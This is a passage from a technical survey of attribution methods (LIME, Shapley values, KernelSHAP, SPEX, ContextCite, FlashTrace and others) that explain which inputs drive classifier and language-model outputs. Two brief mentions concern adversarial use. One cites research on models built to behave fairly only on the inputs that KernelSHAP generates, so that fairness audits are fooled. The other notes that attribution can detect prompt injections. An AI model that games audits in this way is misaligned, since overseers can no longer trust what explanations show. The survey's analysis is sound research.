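| CLIP ViT-L/14, RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| ResNet-101, greedy | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| ResNet-101, PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |
| ResNet-101, RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |

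PhaseWin keeps about 97 percent of greedy search's insertion score with roughly half the runs. Part of its lead over RISE comes from the choice of test, because PhaseWin and greedy search choose regions by the same two quantities that the insertion and deletion scores measure, while RISE optimizes neither.

Gu and colleagues also correct a common justification for greedy search. Greedy search is provably close to optimal when returns diminish, meaning that a region's gain never increases as the set grows. With the objective above, a region adds as much when added first as when added last, because the same four outputs enter both calculations. The objective can therefore meet this condition only if each region always adds the same amount. Gu and colleagues prove their own guarantees under further assumptions about how evidence accumulates across regions.

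### What takes the place of the removed part

A convolutional network cannot process an image with missing pixels, so removed pixels need replacement values. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a token: deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with a special mask token, blocking the model's attention to it, and averaging the predictions over plausible replacements.

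| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Gray or black patch | Its outline can look like an object |
| Blur | The colors and rough shapes that remain may be enough for recognition |
| Mask token or zero embedding | It has no learned meaning unless the model saw it in training |
| Deletion of the word | The rest of the sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else |
| Sample from a generative model | The sample may restore the information that the analyst removed |

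Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the first difficulty with an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may confidently call a balloon. They also found that blurring small regions hardly affected a good classifier, which could fill in the details from what was left.

### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to removal methods is that the altered input is unlike the training data, so the score may change because of that mismatch rather than because information was removed.

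Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found strong evidence of this in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the classifier's predictions included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of patches. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted toward a few classes such as mazes, crosswords and cartons. The predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first, and were largely unrelated to the original class once a quarter of the image was black.

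Attributions based on such outputs are unreliable. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on masked copies of an image. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colors for the masked regions. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under one color matched those under another hardly better than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the classifier's answers no faster than hiding random ones.

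The filler does not always matter this much. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, converted them to on-off masks, and applied these to 5,000 photographs with three fillers: blur, noise and a constant color. All three lowered the scores quickly. The broad location of the evidence can therefore stay the same when the filler changes, at least when the mask is smooth and the analyst has designed the search to avoid artifacts.

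Hase and colleagues question the usual form of the objection. For a single trained model, replacing the features must be what changed the output, because the analyst changed nothing else. They argue that the problem is that people expect an attribution to describe what the model has learned from its data. Training does not determine how the model responds to an input unlike anything in that data, so the response depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights.

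Their example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words and is never trained on the mask token. A word's score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask. Suppose two training runs both produce a probability of 0.9 that "good" is positive, but one produces 0.3 for the mask and the other 0.8. The word then scores 0.6 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "good".

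### Realistic replacements and training on masked inputs

One remedy is to have a generative model fill the gap with replacements that fit the rest of the input, and then average the outputs of the model being explained over them. This takes many more runs, and the result depends on the quality of the generator. The score also now measures what a word adds to its context, which may be much less than the model's reliance on the word. In "The film was ___ and I loved every minute", nearly every plausible word is positive, so "wonderful" would score close to zero even if the model relied on it heavily.

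Some architectures need no filler. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped the patches they wanted to remove. The transformer often kept its original prediction even without large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Without filler, the LIME maps cannot vary with fill color, but they could still be wrong. Better evidence for the maps is that removing the regions LIME picked out changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing random regions did.

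Researchers can also train the model on masked inputs, so that masking no longer produces inputs unlike its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out. Its predictions were then much more stable, and its LIME maps did better than random ones. For text, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with 50 to 95 percent of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets, but made the models much more robust to missing words than a better choice of filler did.

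Such training has two further drawbacks. The attribution describes the retrained model, so it is of little help in explaining a model already in use. Also, a model trained to predict labels from incomplete text learns to use context in place of the missing words, so its output for a masked word should approach its average output over realistic replacements. A word that the context makes predictable will again receive a low score.

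*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, avoids retraining because its language model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens from the start, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a token, to within a stated tolerance.
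- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

Gradients generally fail the agreement condition, and zero vectors and arbitrary masks fail the validity condition in ordinary models. Steerling-8B is designed so that masking a token is valid, and a token's score is the drop in the output logit when the mask replaces it.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate how much masking hurts performance, because the model also has less training and an added layer of human-readable concepts. Developers also have to choose this approach before training begins, although the paper allows for adding the conditions later by fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees.

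Redundancy remains a problem even if the model has seen every combination of masked features in training. If such a model computes OR and both features are 1, each feature gets a leave-one-out score of 0. These scores match the effect of masking either feature alone, but predicting the effect of masking both from them would give no change, while the output actually falls from 1 to 0.

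## How should credit be shared when inputs interact?

Leave-one-out gives both features of an OR a score of zero because it never removes both at once. A method that tries many combinations of features can do better, but it needs a rule for turning the outputs into one score per feature. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its weights as the scores. The Shapley value averages the change in output from adding a feature over all the orders in which features can be added.

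### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model near one input with a linear surrogate:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input. For each copy, draw at random how many parts to keep and then which ones, and remove the rest, for example by turning super-pixels gray.
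3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
5. Select K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear regression on those parts.

The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions. Each input to the surrogate is one if a part is present and zero if it is absent, so each coefficient estimates how much that part's presence adds to the output.

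In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. The training data supported the explanation, since "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

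LIME cannot explain some model behavior. For example, graying out super-pixels will not reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. The model may also be too nonlinear near the input for any linear surrogate to approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

### Kernel width and randomness

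The kernel width can change even the sign of a score. At (2, 1), the two-unit network of the earlier sections has an output of 4 with both features, 6 with x₁ alone, 5 with x₂ alone and 0 with neither. Suppose that LIME sees each of these four copies once, and that D² is the number of features removed. The scores are then:

| Kernel width σ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.87 | −1.87 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
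| 2 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Very large | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy that lacks both features, so the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of (−1, −2). A wide kernel weights all the copies equally. The width matters here only because the features interact. If their effects added up, the surrogate would fit all four copies perfectly and every width would give the same scores.

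Interactions also make the scores depend on which copies LIME happens to draw. If a run misses the copy that lacks both features, the scores are (−1, −2). If it misses the copy with x₂ alone, they are (6, −2). A run can easily cover four copies, but a 13-word sentence has 8,192 copies, more than the 5,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues drew in one of their timing tests.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, because distant copies get little weight. But in a 100-word text, only about 5 percent of the copies lack five words or fewer, so with a narrow kernel the scores depend on a small part of the sample. An analyst can repeat the procedure with new random copies to see which scores are stable, although this takes more computation. Explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.

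### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the features, and the earnings v(S) are the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. We add the features one at a time, credit each with the change it causes, and average over all possible orders. For n features, this gives

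φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 unless both features are present, when it is 1. The feature that comes second therefore gets all the credit:

| Order | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
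|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) instead. The Shapley value moves each feature from its baseline to its final value in one jump, so it never evaluates the function at points in between.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how integrated gradients and the Shapley value are related. Suppose we split the change in each feature into many small steps, treat each step as a separate member of the group, and add the steps in random order. As the steps get smaller, the random paths converge on the straight line, and for a smooth function each feature's total approaches its integrated gradient. The results can be close even without this splitting. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

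When features can only be present or absent, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Symmetry means that two features get equal credit if adding either one to any set of other features has the same effect. When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy these four axioms, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, and integrated gradients can be one of them.

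The proof needs all the axioms. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, claimed that they could replace symmetry with a "consistency" requirement. It says that a feature's score must not fall if its effect on every set stays the same or grows. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample adds features in a single fixed order instead of averaging over orders. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the last feature in the order gets 1 and the other two get 0. This rule satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's requirements, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

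Linearity is the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the sum of two games has little meaning by itself, and that game theorists have called the axiom "mathematically convenient". But without it, a rule could give the same score to every feature that affects the output, even in a linear model whose weights differ greatly.

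### AND and OR get the same scores

Averaging over orders solves the problem of redundant features, but it hides how the features work together. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, three different functions have the same Shapley values:

| | AND | OR | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the first feature added | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Credit for the second feature added | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
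| Output after removing one feature | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the scores can't predict the last row. If the features are two symptoms and the output is a diagnosis, they can't tell whether the model would still make the diagnosis with one symptom missing.

Kumar and colleagues give a more general example, in which a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero in the data, and absent features are averaged out. The output is zero unless every feature is present, so all features get equal credit whatever their values. With two features whose values are 0.1 and 20, the output is 2 and each feature gets 1. Equal credit is defensible because removing either feature makes the output zero, but the scores don't show that the model multiplies the features.

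### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make a regression like LIME's return Shapley values. For a copy that keeps the features in S, the weight is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, copies that keep one or three features have a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two have a weight of 1/8. A nearly empty copy therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives less weight to copies farther from the original.

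The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and to the copy with nothing present, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. This guarantees completeness. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the two scores must add up to 4. The regression finds the scores with that sum that are closest to 6 and 5, the outputs for x₁ alone and x₂ alone. It lowers both by 3.5, which gives the Shapley values, (2.5, 1.5).

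Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, because each feature's score includes its effect on every set of the other features, with a nonzero weight for each. For 100 words, that is about 10³⁰ model runs. Lundberg and Lee's *KernelSHAP* therefore runs its regression on a sample of these sets.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a sample of orders for two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the regression estimate from sampled copies is exact for a linear value function once the copies vary enough to determine the coefficients. The result therefore depends on the sample because of interactions, as it does with LIME. *PolySHAP*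 (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and recommends drawing the copies so that every set size is equally likely, rather than in proportion to w(S).

In a linear model with independent features, Shapley values can be computed without sampling, because each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values for parts of the network in a backward pass like DeepLIFT's. But Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP loses the guarantees of Shapley values, because its scores for x₁x₂x₃ depend on which two features the network multiplies first, as AttnLRP's do.

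### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The Shapley formula takes v(S) as given, but most models can't run with features missing. Sarpong and Commey list three common definitions of an absent feature. The following example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much they can differ. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1):

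| Value of an absent feature | Output with only x₂ present | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Its value in a fixed baseline, here 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| An average over the data, ignoring the features that are present | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
| An average over the data that match the features that are present | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

The last definition, called conditional, gives x₂ half the credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores this way. But conditional averages are hard to compute, so KernelSHAP approximates them by treating the features as independent, which is the second definition.

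Janzing and colleagues argue that the supposed approximation is the right definition. They distinguish a feature of the real world, such as a patient's weight, from the number entered into the program. The output depends only on the numbers entered. To find one number's effect, we should set it and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match it. Correlations between that number and the others then don't affect the result, and we don't need a theory of what causes what in the outside world.

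Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with conditional scores in a real model. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional scores for the other seven were also nonzero. In a fairness audit, such scores could suggest that a model uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

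Conditional scores can also become uninformative when the data are sparse. If a patient shares no exact value with any other patient, any single feature identifies that patient. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so all ten features have equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

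They prefer the fixed baseline, which never gives credit to an unused feature and which the analyst can adapt to the question. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could use the applicant's own age. Age would then score zero, and credit would go only to features the applicant could change. But the analyst has to choose the baseline, and sometimes no choice is clearly best.

Kumar and colleagues think both sides have a serious problem. Replacing features independently creates impossible inputs. Suppose a data set includes x₃ = x₁x₂ as a third feature. For an input of (2, 3, 6), replacing x₃ with another example's value might give (2, 3, −1), which could never occur. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, yet its outputs on them affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved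 fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

An auditor may also want to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. A lender's model might not take an applicant's race as an input but rely on neighborhood as a proxy for it. If the auditor adds race to the list of features, a conditional score can reveal the connection, while a score based on independent replacement will always be zero.

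But adding features to the list can change the other scores. Suppose a model computes A AND B, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time. When both are 1, their conditional Shapley values are 3/8 each. If we add C, an exact copy of B, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The predictions are the same, but A now seems more important than B and C combined. Causal knowledge only partly fixes this. An analyst who knows that C is a consequence of B can average over only the orders in which B is added before C. C then gets nothing and B gets 1/3, but A's score is still 5/12. A and B return to 3/8 each only if C is always added last.

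Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the question is which inputs drove the output, because a number the program never reads cannot have affected the result. Conditional scores are better suited to showing what a feature reveals about the prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, so a published SHAP score is hard to interpret unless its authors say which one they used.

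### Interaction scores

None of these definitions distinguishes AND from OR, because each still produces only one score per feature. A score for the pair can tell them apart. With two features, the interaction is

v(both) − v(x₁ only) − v(x₂ only) + v(neither).

The interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average of x₁ and x₂. A positive interaction means the two features have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means they are partly redundant. With more features, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other features are present.

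The Fourier expansion covers all combinations at once. It writes the output as a sum over all sets of features T:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), where F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S).

Here |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are present, so each term is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. The coefficient F(T) measures how strongly the output depends on the features in T as a combination.

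| | F(∅) | F({1}) | F({2}) | F({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

The coefficients for single features are the same in all three rows, and only the constant and the pair term differ. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows why the Shapley values are also the same. Feature i's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over every set T that contains i and has an odd number of features. Pairs have an even number, so their coefficients are not in the sum, and each feature here gets −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2.

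### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Computing every interaction quickly becomes impossible as the input grows. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, February 2025) reports that earlier methods could handle only about 20 features. Its method handles about 1,000. It relies on sparsity, meaning that nearly all the Fourier coefficients of a language model's output are close to zero.

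SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing each combination. It chooses the masked copies so that the coefficients fall into groups, and the outputs give only each group's sum. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one. SPEX then identifies the set of words that coefficient belongs to. Suppose it reverses the masking of the third word in every copy, restoring the word where it was masked and masking it where it was present. The coefficient changes sign if its set includes the third word and stays the same otherwise. Testing each word of a 1,000-word input separately would take 1,000 reversals. SPEX instead reverses several words at once, choosing them with an error-correcting code of the kind that protects messages on a noisy channel, so the number of reversals grows only with the logarithm of the number of words.

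Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions about texts. They randomly masked parts of each input and measured faithfulness as R², the share of the resulting variation in the model's output that a surrogate predicts. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to 20 percent higher than methods that score features one at a time. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified the double negative.

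Another case used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. When asked whether to pull the lever, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

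SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs for one input. ProxySPEX reduces this about tenfold by using a second regularity. Large interactions tend to come with smaller ones inside them, so if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this by removing one feature at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients. On film reviews and image captions, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

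Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, because they first split on one feature and then look for others that matter within each branch. ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Mask random parts of the input and record the model's output for each copy.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask.
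3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which requires no further runs of the language model.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
5. Fit these coefficients to the recorded outputs again if that improves the predictions.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four data sets, with inputs ranging from 60 image patches and words to 512 words of text. It was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with the lasso, the type ContextCite uses for prompts. ProxySPEX also kept improving as the number of copies grew, after the linear surrogate had stopped. This is good evidence that interactions account for a substantial part of how these models respond to masked text.

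However, the measure gives equal weight to every mask, and nearly all masks of a long text remove about half of it. For a 300-word review, almost every mask removes between 125 and 175 words. A surrogate can predict the outputs for those masks well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one word from the intact review. Butler and colleagues' second test comes closer to measuring that effect. They masked the features that each method ranked as most influential, and masking those chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than masking those chosen by the linear surrogate.

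ProxySPEX can fail when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, neither feature has any effect on average. Splitting on either one alone then doesn't improve a tree's fit, so the tree may miss their interaction. Lists of interactions are also harder to read than one score per word, as both research teams acknowledge.

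In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (May 2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues improved on this approach with ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP also trains trees on masked copies, but calculates their interaction scores directly, without the Fourier step, which can require exponentially more computation as the trees get deeper. It can then estimate the interactions in what the trees failed to predict and add them as a correction. Across 54 data sets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to interactions.

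The correction does not always help, because it adds random error that grows with the number of features and the size of the interactions. For triples among 100 features, Thies and colleagues' rule of thumb requires far more than 10,000 model runs. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. On longer inputs, the scores usually describe the trees alone, so they are only as accurate as the trees are at approximating the model.

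## Which parts of a prompt drove a language model's answer?

The methods so far explain a single number, such as the logit of a class. A language model writes an answer of many tokens, and it may write a different answer the next time. Researchers therefore usually store one answer and use its log-probability as the target score. For a prompt x and a stored answer with tokens y₁ to y_L, this is

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

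To test a passage, the analyst removes it from the prompt, feeds the same stored answer through the model and recomputes F. Suppose a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 with the passage, and 0.1 and 0.8 without it. F falls from −0.92 to −2.53, a drop of 1.61, so the answer is one-fifth as likely without the passage.

The analyst also has to decide which part of the response to score. Many models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. If F covers only the final answer and the original trace is kept, removing a fact from the prompt may have almost no effect, because the model can copy the result from the trace. If F covers the whole response, it includes the effect on the reasoning, but a long trace contributes many more terms to the sum than the short answer.

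Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a method for these services that uses sampled answers instead. They replace a token with a similar one, collect many answers to both prompts, and check whether the two sets differ more than answers to the same prompt differ from each other. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant.

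### ContextCite

Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, especially when an application pastes in retrieved documents, so analysts often score whole sentences. Much of current practice goes back to *ContextCite*, in which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted the surrogate approach of LIME to generated answers:

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random subset, with every subset equally likely, and compute the probability p of the stored answer.
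3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Repeat this for a number of random subsets.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso. Its weight for each sentence is that sentence's score.

In one example, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies of the text. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, but the lasso can find a good solution if nearly all the weights are close to zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the outputs fell into four clusters depending on which of the two were present. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

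ContextCite can also credit two sentences that state the same fact, because about a quarter of its copies of the text lack both. Leave-one-out may miss them because it removes only one sentence at a time. But as with ProxySPEX, nearly all of ContextCite's copies of a long text lack about half of it, so ContextCite's scores may not accurately show the effect of removing one sentence from the full text.

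Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random subsets. With 32 copies, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights nearly matched ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

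Attribution can help find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a document to change the model's answer. In tests with successful attacks, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out is easier to interpret than a surrogate's weights, since each score is simply the drop in F when one sentence is missing. But it needs one model run per sentence, plus one for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reduce this cost in *AttriBoT* with four shortcuts:

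- **Reusing earlier computation.** A transformer that writes from left to right computes keys and values at each position from the preceding text only. Removing the 50th sentence leaves those of the first 49 unchanged, so the program can store and reuse them. This saves about half the arithmetic, and made the computation about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Paragraphs first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from those. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping two takes 20 removals instead of 50, and half of them are on a much shorter text.
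- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the scores for the large model's stored answer.
- **A smaller model as a filter.** The small model discards the sentences that seem unimportant, and the large model scores the rest.

Liu and colleagues checked the assumptions behind these shortcuts on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. Scores from a 70-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as it was without them, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer.

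The shortcuts approximate leave-one-out, so they also handle redundant text poorly. Searching by paragraph can make this worse, because if two paragraphs contain the same crucial fact, removing either one changes little, and the search may discard both before testing their sentences. The high correlations are averages over many sentences, so individual scores can still be misleading. For example, a small model may depend on a passage for a fact that the large model learned in training, and its score for that passage would then be misleading.

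### Influence that passes through generated text

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", and answers "10". A method that explains the answer token will mostly credit "12 − 2 = 10", because that text comes just before the answer and contains it. The number of boxes in the prompt affected the answer through the 12, but it gets little credit.

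Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, find several facts in a long text, and used AttnLRP to attribute its correct answers. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. Even when they ranked only the prompt's tokens, the top tenth contained less than 10 percent of the key evidence, compared with 26 percent when the model answered without reasoning.

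Walker and Ewetz proposed a remedy, CAGE, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025). CAGE works with any attribution method that scores a generated sentence against all the text before it. For each generated sentence, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the weights of the earlier sentences add up to 1. To score a prompt sentence, it multiplies the weights along each path from that sentence to the answer and adds up the products.

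For example, take two prompt sentences, P₁ and P₂, one reasoning sentence and an answer:

| | Weight from P₁ | Weight from P₂ | Weight from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer, all paths | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 | |

The direct weights rank P₂ above P₁, but P₁ ranks first when paths through the reasoning are included. If A is the matrix of all the direct weights, the sum over paths is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, so a program can compute it in one step.

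Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. In one problem, direct attribution missed two of the sentences needed for the answer, while CAGE identified them all. The researchers counted a needed sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50 percent of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average, but coverage often remained low. For example, with simple removal as the underlying method, it rose from 26 to 44 percent for Llama-3-8B. CAGE also did better than direct attribution in all 80 comparisons that involved removing sentences in order of their scores.

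CAGE drops negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative scores made the results worse, since they can cancel or grow when multiplied along a path. CAGE also scales the weights to sum to 1, so the prompt always receives a total of 1 for each generated sentence, even if the model answered from what it learned in training and hardly used the prompt. ContextCite's scores would be more informative in that case because they would all be close to zero.

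### FlashTrace

CAGE needs scores for every generated sentence, which is slow for long responses. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, treats a whole span of generated tokens as a single target. In an attention layer, source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is a vector that depends only on the source. The contribution to the whole span is therefore

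Σᵢ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ,

and the program only has to compute vⱼ once, however long the span is. It scores a contribution z to a total y by how much the size of y would shrink without it, max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖), where the size is the sum of the absolute values. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2.

FlashTrace first attributes the final answer. It then attributes the reasoning in a second pass, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first. Suppose the first pass gives 0.1 to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second gives 0.4 to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Further passes can trace the remaining 0.54, but Pan and colleagues found one extra pass enough for most purposes.

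For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest earlier method in the comparison took over 38 minutes. On questions that require several facts, tracing every token separately gave a slightly better deletion score, 0.116 compared with 0.128 (lower is better), but took about 15 times as long.

Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much information from a token reaches the answer, not the token's direct causal effect. The two can differ because FlashTrace treats the attention weights as fixed. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DeltaTrace* where the weights matter. A passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question asks about "the author of the play". That phrase determines which name the model should use, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

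### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, starts with a measured change in F and divides it among the prompt's tokens:

1. Run the model on the real prompt with the stored response, and compute F.
2. Replace all the tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. Run the model again with the same response.
3. Work backward from F. At each operation, use the slope between the values from the two runs in place of the gradient.
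4. Multiply the resulting slopes for each token by the change in its embedding, and add up the products.

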